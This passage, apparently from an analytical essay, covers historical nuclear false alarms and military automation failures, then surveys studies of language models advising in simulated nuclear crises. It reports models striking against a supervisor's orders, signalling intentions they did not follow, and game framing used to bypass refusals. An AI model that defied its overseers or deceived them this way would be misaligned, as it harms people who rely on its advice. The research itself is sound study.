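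Senators Hart and Goldwater write that the United States was in no way close to nuclear war during these false alarms, but in 1985 the GAO told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The senators have the better case if one looks only at the American side, since many decisions separate starting a bomber's engines from launching an attack. But the danger also depended on how Soviet forces reacted. Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter after the 1979 alarm that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". When reporters asked whether Soviet officers might respond to an American alert by raising their own, a US defense official would say only that he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

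### Petrov's decision

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the command centre for Soviet early-warning satellites that had formally entered service nine months earlier. The computer reported one American missile launch and, a few minutes later, several more, which it classed as a missile attack. Petrov's crew found no malfunction in the equipment or software, but operators could also look at the picture from the satellite's sensors, which did not confirm the launches. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. He decided in less than five minutes, largely on a guess, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*.

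Petrov guessed that the alarm was false because a surprise attack seemed unlikely even in a tense year, a real one would have involved far more than a handful of missiles, and he knew that the system was new and unreliable. A high-level commission reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting. According to RFE/RL, the cause was sunlight reflected off the tops of clouds, which a program should have filtered out. His superiors first praised him and later reprimanded him over his paperwork.

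The popular claim that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war is harder to support. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, notes that the computer's alarm had probably already reached the General Staff. There is no evidence that anyone there was preparing to act on it. Even if they had acted, Soviet procedure allowed the leadership to send only a preliminary command, which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order. The leaders would then normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before giving that order. Podvig considers the danger "somewhat exaggerated".

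This seems right, and it gives much of the credit to a procedure that could tolerate a bad warning system rather than to the man. Russia may have less of this protection today. Since 2020, its doctrine has mentioned using nuclear weapons in response to reliable data of a missile launch, though Podvig thinks the underlying procedure has probably not changed much.

Soviet officers also protected themselves by distrusting their machines. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent about thirty missile force command centres an order to go on combat alert. One centre obeyed, and the others recognised the order as a mistake. Their distrust was fortunate in this case, but a government could hardly adopt it as a policy, because it needs its real orders to be obeyed.

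### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it detected the aircraft, which had just taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that both airliners and fighters used. The *Vincennes* fired two missiles seven minutes after the airliner took off.

The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, one of the most advanced air-defence systems of its day. Its recordings show an airliner climbing steadily at moderate speed. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reported at the time that the crew believed the aircraft was descending towards them at the speed of a fighter. Crew members also recalled a "Mode II" signal, a military identification code they associated with Iran's F-14s, but none of the recordings contains one, according to the Iran Chamber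 Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*. Another American warship nearby, the *Sides*, identified the aircraft as non-hostile seconds before the launch. Snopes notes that the *Vincennes* sent seven radio warnings on emergency frequencies but none on the air traffic control frequencies, where an airline pilot was most likely to respond.

The Navy's formal inquiry, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988), put much of the blame on stress and on the crew's unconscious distortion of the data. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, concluded that the captain had acted reasonably in the time he had. The defense secretary approved the findings and had the one administrative censure withdrawn. Operators had to compare successive altitude readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and Crowe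 also wanted engineers to consider a display that showed this plainly.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) uses the case as an example of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is more reliable than one's own judgment. According to the paper, Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected this, which goes further than the other evidence. Aegis recorded a "Mode III" signal, which both civilian and military aircraft use, so the signal couldn't have shown which kind this was. The recordings do show that the altitude and speed data were correct and that the crew acted on something else. Arkin's explanation, that people fit new information to what they already expect, accounts for this well, whether or not the crew consciously rejected the machine's answer.

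### The Patriot shootings

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The Patriot air-defence system tracks objects by radar, classifies them by how they fly, and can either recommend an attack or carry it out. Its computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, so the battery itself appeared to be the target. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They sent an electronic request for identification, got no answer, and fired.

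A British board of inquiry found several causes. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad, so an aircraft coming in to land could meet them. The battery had no link to the wider air-defence network because its communications equipment hadn't arrived. The crew had trained much more to recognise generic threats than false ones.

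Two days later an American F-16 pilot attacked a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft. On 2 April, a Patriot killed US Navy pilot Nathan White after the system misidentified his F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. According to Scharre, batteries were by then keeping their launchers on standby so that the system couldn't fire on its own. When a missile seemed to be approaching, an officer ordered the launchers made ready. Because the system was still in automatic mode, it fired without a further order.

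In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach made sense for a war with heavy missile attacks, in which hesitation would be fatal, but in Iraq almost everything in the sky was friendly. The task force recommended changing the software, displays and training to give operators more control.

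### Who was right, and who was overruled

The cases differ in two respects: whether the machine was right, and whether people acted on what it reported.

| | People acted on it | People set it aside |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Machine wrong** | Patriot, 2003: three allied airmen killed | NORAD, 1979 and 1980, and Petrov, 1983: no launch |
| **Machine right** | Ordinary use, which hardly anyone records | *Vincennes*, 1988: 290 people killed |

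The upper left cell is slightly oversimplified. SAC also acted on wrong data in 1980, going as far as starting engines, and a misunderstood setting contributed as much as trust did to the second Patriot shooting.

A rule that a person must approve every attack would not have saved the airliner or the Tornado, because a person approved both attacks. The cases do not support deferring to the machine either, since in 1980 that would have meant believing that 2,020 missiles were on their way. The people who judged correctly had a second source of information that did not pass through the faulty component. SAC could see the direct sensor data, and Petrov had the picture from the satellite. The Patriot crew in Kuwait was cut off from the network through which it might have learned about the Tornado.

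The *Vincennes* shows that a second source isn't enough. Its crew had correct data on their own consoles and another warship close by, but they were in a battle and expected an attack. Petrov also judged by what he expected, but he thought an American surprise attack was unlikely, and he was right. An officer with the same data two weeks into a war between the superpowers might have concluded that the attack was real.

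### Are such accidents inevitable?

After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory, which he set out in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that two features of a system, *interactive complexity* and *tight coupling*, make serious accidents unavoidable in the long run. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot see. Tight coupling means that one event leads quickly to the next, with little slack for anyone to step in. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, though they may be rare.

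Perrow also thought that adding safeguards could make matters worse, because each safeguard is one more part that can interact with the rest. Engineers introduced NORAD's routine message, for example, to make the warning system more dependable, but it allowed a failing chip to produce a false warning of nuclear attack.

The rival view, usually called high reliability theory, came from Berkeley researchers who studied organisations that did dangerous work with remarkably few disasters, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They credited leaders who prioritised safety, backup for both people and equipment, junior staff who had the authority to act on problems, and constant training and learning from mistakes. On this view, a military can operate automated weapons safely if it runs them as well as it runs its flight decks.

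In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons. He sided more with Perrow because he found many more close calls than he thought high reliability theory could explain, although the absence of any accidental nuclear war seemed to favour that theory. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his account, officials blamed the NORAD false alarms on a cheap chip or somebody with the wrong tape, when the faults pointed to deeper problems in the design of the command system, and they persuaded themselves that the system was foolproof.

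Sagan also asks what would have happened if a false alert had coincided with a Soviet missile test, which was plausible. On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles in a training exercise. One appeared to threaten the United States, which led to a threat assessment conference. The chip failed eleven weeks later. If both had happened on the same morning, the sensors would have shown real missiles, and the staff would have lost their best reason for dismissing the numbers on the screen.

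High reliability theorists can answer that the two events didn't coincide, that staff caught every error, and that NORAD learned, since it launched ten fighters in November 1979 and none in June 1980. The dispute is hard to settle with cases like these. Normal accident theory doesn't predict when an accident will happen, so a decade without one can't refute it, and high reliability theorists can always reply that an organisation that failed was not well run.

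How fast organisations learn is a better test of the theories, and on this the record slightly favours Perrow and Sagan. NORAD fixed the causes it found, but only after the second alarm in a week. The Patriot force killed again within a fortnight of the first shooting, and the thorough review came after the war. Secrecy slows learning further. Podvig says it is not known whether the Soviet and Russian nuclear forces learned from their own incidents at all.

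High reliability also depends on practice. A carrier's crew lands aircraft every day and finds out at once whether each landing went well. Nobody has such experience with nuclear attack, and a Patriot crew may train for years before its first minute of combat. The methods that work on flight decks are therefore most likely to work for military AI in jobs that staff do constantly and can check, such as sorting imagery. They would help much less in the rare emergencies where a mistake would be worst. In those cases, it seems better to loosen the coupling between warning and response, as the Soviet Union did by waiting for explosions before launching.

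### How far a few near misses can take the argument

None of these nuclear alarms led to a war. One that ended in a nuclear exchange would have left few archives or historians, so the surviving cases will tend to make human judgment look good. As with the Cold War's proxy wars, the absence of a catastrophe doesn't rule out a substantial risk. Sixty years without an accidental nuclear launch is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a constant risk of about 5% a year.

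The cases also don't show how many chances each system had to fail. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences on possible threats to North America in the 18 months to June 1980, on top of 3,703 routine ones. Only four alarms reached the next level, two caused by real objects in flight (the Soviet exercise and a rocket body falling out of orbit) and two by NORAD's own equipment. That small number suggests the system filtered alarms well, though before June 1980 NORAD kept no record of false messages from its own computers and communications equipment, and its staff could only estimate two or three a year. For the Patriot, the Defense Science Board noted 41,000 coalition flights in the first 30 days and about 60 batteries, which meant millions of occasions on which a battery might have misidentified a friendly aircraft. Three deaths may therefore reflect a very low error rate, but a low rate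 wasn't good enough given how often the system had to identify aircraft correctly.

The stories themselves are not always reliable. In the best-known American one, Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, is told by telephone at 3 a.m. that 2,200 missiles are coming, and learns that the alarm is false a minute before he means to call the president. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this to 9 November 1979, while Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. The GAO lists a threat assessment conference for 6 June 1980, but a White House memo written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), indicates that the alarm never reached that stage. Boris Yeltsin claimed that he had used his nuclear briefcase when a Norwegian research rocket triggered a Russian radar alarm in January 1995, but Podvig cites evidence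 that aides demonstrated it to him the next day. These disputes bear on how close anyone came to launching, which is the part people cite most often, but they do not change what the machines did.

The hardest step is applying lessons from this equipment to a frontier model. Some of the faults carry over directly because they arose around the software: a test that leaked into the live system, a badly designed message, and a setting that an officer misunderstood. OpenAI's hacking test of July 2026 also reached beyond the test into the real world. But the errors of 1980 were easy to spot because the numbers changed erratically, the command posts disagreed, and one display reported that missiles had already hit a country that was undamaged. Kahn and colleagues observe that AI errors now tend to be plausible. A model that wrongly concluded that an attack was under way might give every command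 post the same coherent account, with reasons.

Better performance could also remove the distrust that helped Petrov. He doubted the satellites partly because they were new and often wrong. A much better system would still produce a few false alarms, but officers would not be in the habit of doubting it. Podvig makes a related point about the telephone call from SAC to NORAD on 3 June, which helped because NORAD's staff could check their own sensors and report that they showed nothing. If the screen had shown an AI system's assessment, and NORAD didn't know how the system had reached it either, the call might not have settled whether the alarm was false.

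## Language models in simulated crises

To study what a frontier model would recommend to a commander in a nuclear crisis, researchers give models the role of a leader, or a leader's adviser, in a simulated one. The accident record can't answer this question because it covers machines that reported what their sensors had supposedly detected. The simulation results look contradictory. In one study nuclear weapons featured in almost every game, while in another the models chose to use them in fewer than 2% of their answers. The difference seems to come mostly from how the researchers set up the crisis. Armed forces will write their own prompts, so their wording may also affect what a model recommends.

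### The first experiments

Much of the later work builds on a 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes the study's design in detail. In each simulation, a single model played eight invented countries, each with its own history and goals, for 14 simulated days. Every day, each country chose from 27 actions, from peace talks to a nuclear strike, and a language model then described the consequences. Rivera's team tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, and ran each simulation ten times.

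All five models escalated at first, none became more peaceful over the two weeks, and the researchers found no pattern that predicted when a model would escalate. But Fujimoto and Benz point out that peaceful actions outnumbered escalatory ones and that violent or nuclear actions were rare. Average scores can hide this, because a nuclear strike scored 60 points and the most peaceful actions scored −2, so it took 30 of those actions to offset one strike.

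GPT-4-Base, the only model not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), escalated most. In RLHF, people rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind of answers those people prefer. One model isn't much evidence, but the result suggests that this training makes models more restrained.

In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) says only that the models' answers could be more aggressive and that they shifted when the scenario changed, which is closer to the study's own wording. Shrivastava and colleagues found that rewording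 a crisis prompt, or running the same prompt again, could change a model's decision.

These models are now several generations old, but Xu and colleagues got similar results in 2025 with 12 newer ones, including Claude 3.5 and OpenAI's o1, according to Fujimoto and Benz. In their simulations, models also launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not remove the risk.

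### Payne's nuclear tournament

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, tested how models behave when they face each other over many turns and can build a reputation. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games of a simulated nuclear crisis, for a total of 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself.

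The two countries resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha has better technology, 1,944 nuclear warheads and a young president who worries about looking weak. Beta has a much larger army, 347 warheads and an unpredictable premier. The seven scenarios include a race for minerals, a test of an alliance and a fear that the other side is about to strike first. A turn works like this:

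1. Each model assesses the situation, its own abilities and its opponent's credibility.
2. It forecasts the opponent's next action.
3. It announces what it intends to do (the *signal*) and separately chooses what it will really do (the *action*).
4. The program reveals both actions at once and shifts territory towards the side that acted more forcefully, in proportion to the gap.

A side that gets far enough ahead wins outright. The actions come from a 30-rung ladder that Payne adapted from the strategist Herman Kahn. The ladder runs from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models received a description of each rung but not its numerical value.

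Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games and strategic nuclear threats, such as targeting the other side's cities, in 76%. The table shows how often each model reached each level in its 14 appearances. A model's game against itself counts as two appearances.

| Model | Nuclear signalling or higher | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Strategic nuclear threat or higher | All-out nuclear war |
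| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14%, never by choice |

Press reports disagreed about what the 95% meant. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported nuclear use in 95% of games, while King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), described the 95% as signalling or threats. Each report has some basis, since Payne's paper gives 95% for both tactical use and signalling by both sides. But his count of nuclear use may be slightly too high, because it includes every action at or above the rung for a tactical strike, and threats against cities sit above that rung. A model that threatened a city without ever firing a weapon would therefore count as having used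 nuclear weapons. Payne mentions three strategic threats made before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

Nuclear threats rarely made the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of actions at any nuclear level, and after 18% of those at the tactical level or above.

Eight of the 30 rungs were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them. The mildest action any model took, returning all forces to their starting positions, made up 6.9% of choices. Payne calls the lack of concessions puzzling and somewhat alarming. He suggests that training may have taught the models how to escalate but not how to give way, or that they treat any concession as a disaster for their reputation.

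A simpler explanation is the game's design. Under the rules, a side that backs down loses territory, and the prompt for the alliance scenario includes a warning that looking weak will set off a cascade of defections. A strategic threat also counts as an ordinary nuclear threat until one side has used a nuclear weapon, so the first nuclear strike makes later threats worth more. A game in which both countries could gain from peace would be a fairer test of whether models can compromise.

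Payne could study deception because the models signalled their intentions separately from their actions. Claude and GPT-5.2 did roughly what they had announced about three-quarters of the time, and Gemini half the time. Claude's actions reliably matched its signals at low levels of escalation, but in the middle of the ladder, where nuclear threats begin, it went further than it had announced in 70% of cases. Payne interprets this as a deliberate strategy, and some of Claude's written reasoning supports him. But his appendices are inconsistent about whether a model saw its opponent's signal in time. One describes signals as communication within a turn. Another states that they became visible only on the next turn, when the opponent could already see the action. If the second account is right, a false signal could affect a model's reputation but could not mislead the opponent about the current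 turn.

### Deadlines and accidents

Nine of the games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline at turn 12, 15 or 20, when whoever held more territory won if nobody had already won outright. Deadlines affected GPT-5.2 more than any other model. It lost every open-ended game against a rival and won 75% of its games with a deadline, while Claude's win rate fell from 100% to 33%. GPT-5.2 typically went no further than moving tactical nuclear weapons forward in open-ended games, but escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack when there was a deadline.

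In one game, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns. On that basis, Gemini predicted another conventional move on turn 19, but GPT-5.2 chose a series of tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". Tests without a deadline would have made GPT-5.2 look much safer than it was.

The deadline may not be the only cause of the escalation, because the scenarios with deadlines also had higher stakes. In the first-strike scenario, the prompt includes a warning that the side that hesitates "faces total annihilation" and states that success requires decisive nuclear action. A model that then uses nuclear weapons is close to following instructions. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario. The race for minerals is better evidence of the deadline's effect, since the only threat in the prompt is economic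 and technological decline, and GPT-5.2 still reached the level of nuclear use in both of its games.

All-out nuclear war happened three times in the simulations. Gemini chose it once, in the first-strike scenario. GPT-5.2 reached it twice without choosing it, because of a rule that Payne had added to simulate technical failures and unauthorised acts. Whenever a model took a nuclear action, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three rungs higher on the escalation ladder. Only the side whose action was replaced learned that this was an accident. This rule turned the series of "strictly limited" strikes into an attack on cities.

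A LessWrong post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that these accidents always made things worse. The criticism is fair, because real failures can also weaken an attack, as when a missile doesn't launch or an officer doesn't pass on an order. The accidents were also common; the post counts 46 in 21 games. At a 10% chance per action, a model that took ten nuclear-level actions would have a 65% chance of at least one accident (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

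The rule also affects comparisons between models. Payne writes at one point that GPT-5.2 "proved willing" to reach all-out war, but stresses elsewhere that it never chose to. Claude never reached all-out war, but this may be partly luck, because it often chose a rung from which an accident could have taken it to the top. The table's other columns also include accidents, so some crossings of lower thresholds may be unintended too.

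### What critics say about the tournament

Payne (2026) called his results "sobering" in *Shall we play a game?*. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* noted that the results had not been peer reviewed. Payne says that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all his findings, that newer models would soon replace the ones he tested, and that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions.

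Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who both run wargames with human players, published the most detailed criticism. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), they argue that wargames are for studying how people make decisions, so a game between models is evidence about models but says very little about how a nuclear crisis between human leaders would go. This is a good reason not to use Payne's games to test theories of deterrence, as he does at length. The objection is much weaker for anyone deciding whether a model should advise a commander, because that person wants to know how models behave.

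Panda and Reddie also think the escalation is unsurprising. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Officials discuss their doubts in private, so those doubts don't appear in training data. The public record that a model learns from would therefore contain far more about how to threaten than about how to accept a defeat. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training a model on different texts. If it is true, the problem is partly fixable, and Panda and Reddie suggest that strategists write more about how to end wars.

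They seem to misread Payne on one point, the effect of RLHF. He suggests that it gave GPT-5.2 a preference for restraint which a deadline could overcome, but they credit him with nearly the opposite idea, that it makes models escalate. The behaviour of GPT-4-Base in 2024 fits his version better.

Payne anticipates the objection that his Cold War setting primed the models to behave like cold warriors. He replies that each model played both countries, and that the three models behaved very differently although they had the same prompts. The prompts therefore don't explain the differences between the models, but they could still have made all three escalate more.

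### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

In August 2026, CSIS and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, published a much larger but simpler test. Most nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of nuclear decisions, so Jensen and colleagues assumed that models would influence those decisions through the advice and analysis leaders receive. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of which describe a crisis or conflict. The others are about whether to cooperate on arms control, whether to build nuclear weapons and how strongly to oppose another country's nuclear programme.

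Researchers put different real countries into the same crisis scenario and varied a few sentences, which produced 9,514 prompts. For each prompt, the model had to recommend one of five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. Eight models answered each prompt five times, which gave 380,560 answers.

No model recommended nuclear use in more than 1.9% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Threats were much more common. The share of nuclear options, counting both threats and use, ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Jensen and colleagues see some support for a nuclear taboo in the models, but worry that software that suggests nuclear threats so readily could make them seem normal.

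The models' choices varied widely with the country they were advising. They chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers on average when advising North Korea, compared with 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. These differences may reflect the countries' actual policies rather than bias. Pakistan's posture includes the threat of early nuclear use, and a quarter of the answers for China that the researchers examined closely mentioned its policy of no first use. Still, a model that portrays North Korea as quick to make nuclear threats could lead its users to expect them, and the tests can't show whether that expectation is accurate. An earlier benchmark by some of the same researchers found that models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain, according to Elbaum and Panter, but it covered many kinds of force and used older models.

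Adding sentences about a threat to national survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate significantly for only three of the eight models. The increase was 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 points each for GPT-5.2 and GLM.

The answers were also unstable, with all five runs agreeing on only 43% of the crisis prompts. A model that picked the same option 85% of the time on every prompt would give five identical answers about as often (0.85⁵, or 44%), but at least four of its runs would agree on 84% of prompts. The actual figure was 67%, so the models seem to answer some prompts consistently and others almost at random. On 24% of the prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked once would see one answer and a reason for it, with no sign that another run might have gone the other way.

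Consistency doesn't make an answer safe, however. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers, but it recommended nuclear use more often than any other model. It also had the highest share of answers choosing no escalation, at 58%, so calling it a hawk or a dove would be misleading. Behaviour in a crisis didn't predict behaviour elsewhere. Claude was among the least forceful models in the crises, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven.

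The researchers checked the multiple-choice format in two ways. They shuffled the order of the options on every run and found that position had only small effects. They also repeated some prompts with "None of the above" as an extra option. Models chose it in 19% of crisis answers and in 14 of 24 answers on arms control, and in all 14 the model proposed cooperation with conditions. Some of the apparent opposition to arms control may therefore come from the original question, which allowed only yes or no.

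### The same question in other languages

A smaller study, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), tested whether the language of a prompt changes a model's advice. Nine models advised a country called Alpha in the last round of a contest over a resource. Alpha has nuclear weapons and its rival, Beta, does not. A launch destroys Beta and wins the game at once, with no possible retaliation. Alpha's leaders expect the adviser to "WIN", according to the prompt, which never mentions civilians or ethics.

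In one version, Alpha already leads by 55% to 10% and will win without launching. The table shows how often each of four models launched anyway, out of 30 runs in each language.

| Model | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 97% | 100% | 93% |

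Touchent then tested the language of the reasoning separately from the language of the prompt. Given an English prompt, Claude Sonnet launched in 37% of runs when told to reason in Japanese and 93% when told to reason in English. With no instruction about reasoning, it had launched in 40% of runs on the same prompt, so an apparently neutral request to write out the analysis in English more than doubled the rate.

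Claude's Japanese reasoning often mentioned moral cost and civilian lives, although the prompt did not. Touchent suggests that Japanese texts about nuclear weapons focus more on victims, and that models draw on these texts when reasoning in Japanese. The results fit this explanation only in part. Claude Sonnet used moral language even more often in French, but Gemini's launch rate rose from 53% to 100% in French, and using Portuguese led Claude Opus to start launching when the two sides were evenly matched. Claude Opus 4.6 translated the prompts, so small differences in wording may also have affected the results. The firmer conclusion is that a safety test in English doesn't cover a model's behaviour in other languages. Allies who ask the same model the same question in their own languages could get conflicting advice.

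### Why the results differ so much

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies, which makes it possible to compare the set-ups while keeping the model roughly constant.

| | Payne | Jensen and colleagues | Touchent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions per crisis | About 16 turns on average | One | One, after nine scripted rounds |
| Task | Win a contest for territory | Recommend a course of action | Win a contest for a resource |
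| Result of a nuclear strike | Can gain territory, but the enemy can strike back | None, because the test ends with the answer | Certain victory without retaliation |
| Countries | Invented | Real | Invented |
| Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 | At or above that level in 64% of appearances | Under 2% of answers | 93% to 100% of answers |

Part of the gap between Payne's results and the benchmark's arises because Payne counts games, while Jensen and colleagues count single answers. An average game lasts 16 turns and has two players, so it contains 32 choices. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, 48% of games would include at least one. At 9% per choice, 95% of games would. Choices in a crisis aren't independent, because one strike tends to provoke another, so the true rate per choice was probably higher than 9%. But the models could still have launched nuclear strikes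 in 95% of games while doing something else on most turns.

The goal seems to matter more than the number of turns. Touchent asked for a single decision, as the benchmark did, and GPT-5.2 still launched nearly every time. He explicitly instructed the model to win, and his rules attach no penalty to a launch. In the benchmark there was nothing to win, so adding sentences about national survival and nuclear strikes moved the results by only a few points.

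The options also made a difference, because the benchmark included a peaceful option that didn't lose the game, which Payne's game effectively lacked. Nuclear options were not more common in Payne's game, where they made up ten of the 30 rungs, compared with two in five options in the benchmark. The benchmark also used real countries, which have their own policies, whereas Payne's invented countries had only the character he gave them, and he gave one a premier with a high tolerance for risk.

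Nobody has yet varied these features one at a time, so the explanation is partly a guess. One test would be to rerun Payne's games with the same models and scenarios but with scoring that rewards both sides for avoiding war. If nuclear use remained common, his more worrying interpretation would look much stronger.

A staff officer would probably ask about real countries and usually want several options, as in the benchmark, but the request would come with a mission and often a deadline, as in the games. The results suggest that how officers describe that mission could matter as much as which model the military buys.

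### Prompts and settings that reduce escalation

If small changes to a prompt can make a model more dangerous, other small changes should make it safer. Elbaum and Panter tested this on a version of Rivera and colleagues' simulation. They used Mistral-7B, a small open model that they expected to escalate easily because its developers had done little safety training. They changed either the prompt or the *temperature*, which controls how random the model's word choices are, and ran each variant ten times.

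| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of research on escalation added | Less than 1 point lower | 8% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against the risk of provoking others | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to consider how to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Nuclear actions were already rare, at 0.08 per country in each run, or about six across all eight countries and ten runs. The instruction to consider de-escalation eliminated them. Telling the model what scholars know about escalation had much less effect than telling it to consider de-escalation. Even with the best changes, the countries had escalated somewhat by the end of the two weeks.

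Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, since users without technical skills can manage escalation at no cost. Their experiment supports a more modest claim, because it used only one small model and one starting scenario. It also scored only escalation, so a country that let its enemies take everything could have done very well. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that they didn't measure whether the countries achieved their aims. A commander needs advice that is good as well as calm, and sometimes a firm response is better.

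A headquarters that fears being too slow or timid could undo the prompt-based remedy by removing the 50 words about de-escalation or replacing them with an instruction to win. Lowering the temperature makes the model repeat its most likely answer, which helps if that answer is sound but could also hide the model's uncertainty from users. Running a question several times and showing the officer every answer might be more useful.

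These measures are easy enough that any force using such models should adopt them. They weaken the case for banning models from planning work where staff have time to compare answers. They help much less in a crisis where commanders have only minutes to decide, because nobody will be editing prompts then.

### People in the same games, and newer models

Payne compares his models with real leaders, none of whom has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. Those leaders stood to lose real cities, whereas a person playing for points might also fire a tactical nuclear weapon on the last turn rather than lose. Of these studies, only the one by Lamparth and colleagues compared models with people, and it left out nuclear weapons and used models that are now obsolete. Until human experts play Payne's game under the same rules, nobody can tell whether the models are unusually aggressive or the game leads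 people to escalate too.

Jensen and colleagues deliberately left out human answers, because experts disagree so much that the study would have needed a large and varied group of them. Measuring that disagreement would be useful, because the models' inconsistency would look less alarming if five experts agreed on even fewer than 43% of the crisis prompts. A commander can, however, ask an expert to explain a change of mind.

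It is also unclear how seriously to take a model's behaviour when the prompt calls the scenario a game. Touchent chose that framing because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when he asked directly whether to launch. His results therefore describe what the models do once the framing has bypassed their refusals, so the results are a poor guide to how an ordinary chatbot would behave. They may be a better guide to military use, because a defence ministry won't buy a planning tool that refuses to discuss nuclear weapons, and wargames are among the first uses armed forces have in mind.

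None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra or other models of its generation. Touchent and Jensen and colleagues used later Claude and Gemini models than Payne did, and some of these models were much more restrained. In its English runs, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched unless Alpha was losing, but it launched in 90% of the runs where Alpha was losing. The tests differed as well as the models, so these results don't establish a trend. Developers also don't publish enough about how they train their models to explain the difference in restraint.

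Results from testing a model on its own may not hold for the product an armed force installs, which will have its own instructions, documents and software connections. Jensen and colleagues therefore want independent tests of each system as its users will configure it. In the same tests, a ministry could also make the missing comparison by having its own officers answer the same questions, some with the model's advice and some without.

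## Experiments on people who take advice or threats from machines

Researchers have already compared people's judgments before and after machine advice, though on a much simpler task, telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones. The results bear on whether a person in the loop is a real safeguard. That person may rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, which is called *automation bias*, or less than it warrants, which is called *algorithm aversion* and may have played a part in the *Vincennes* disaster.

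### How the aircraft test works

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave the test to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. It runs as follows:

1. The respondent learns to tell the two sides' aircraft apart by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail.
2. Five practice rounds follow, with no time limit and with immediate feedback.
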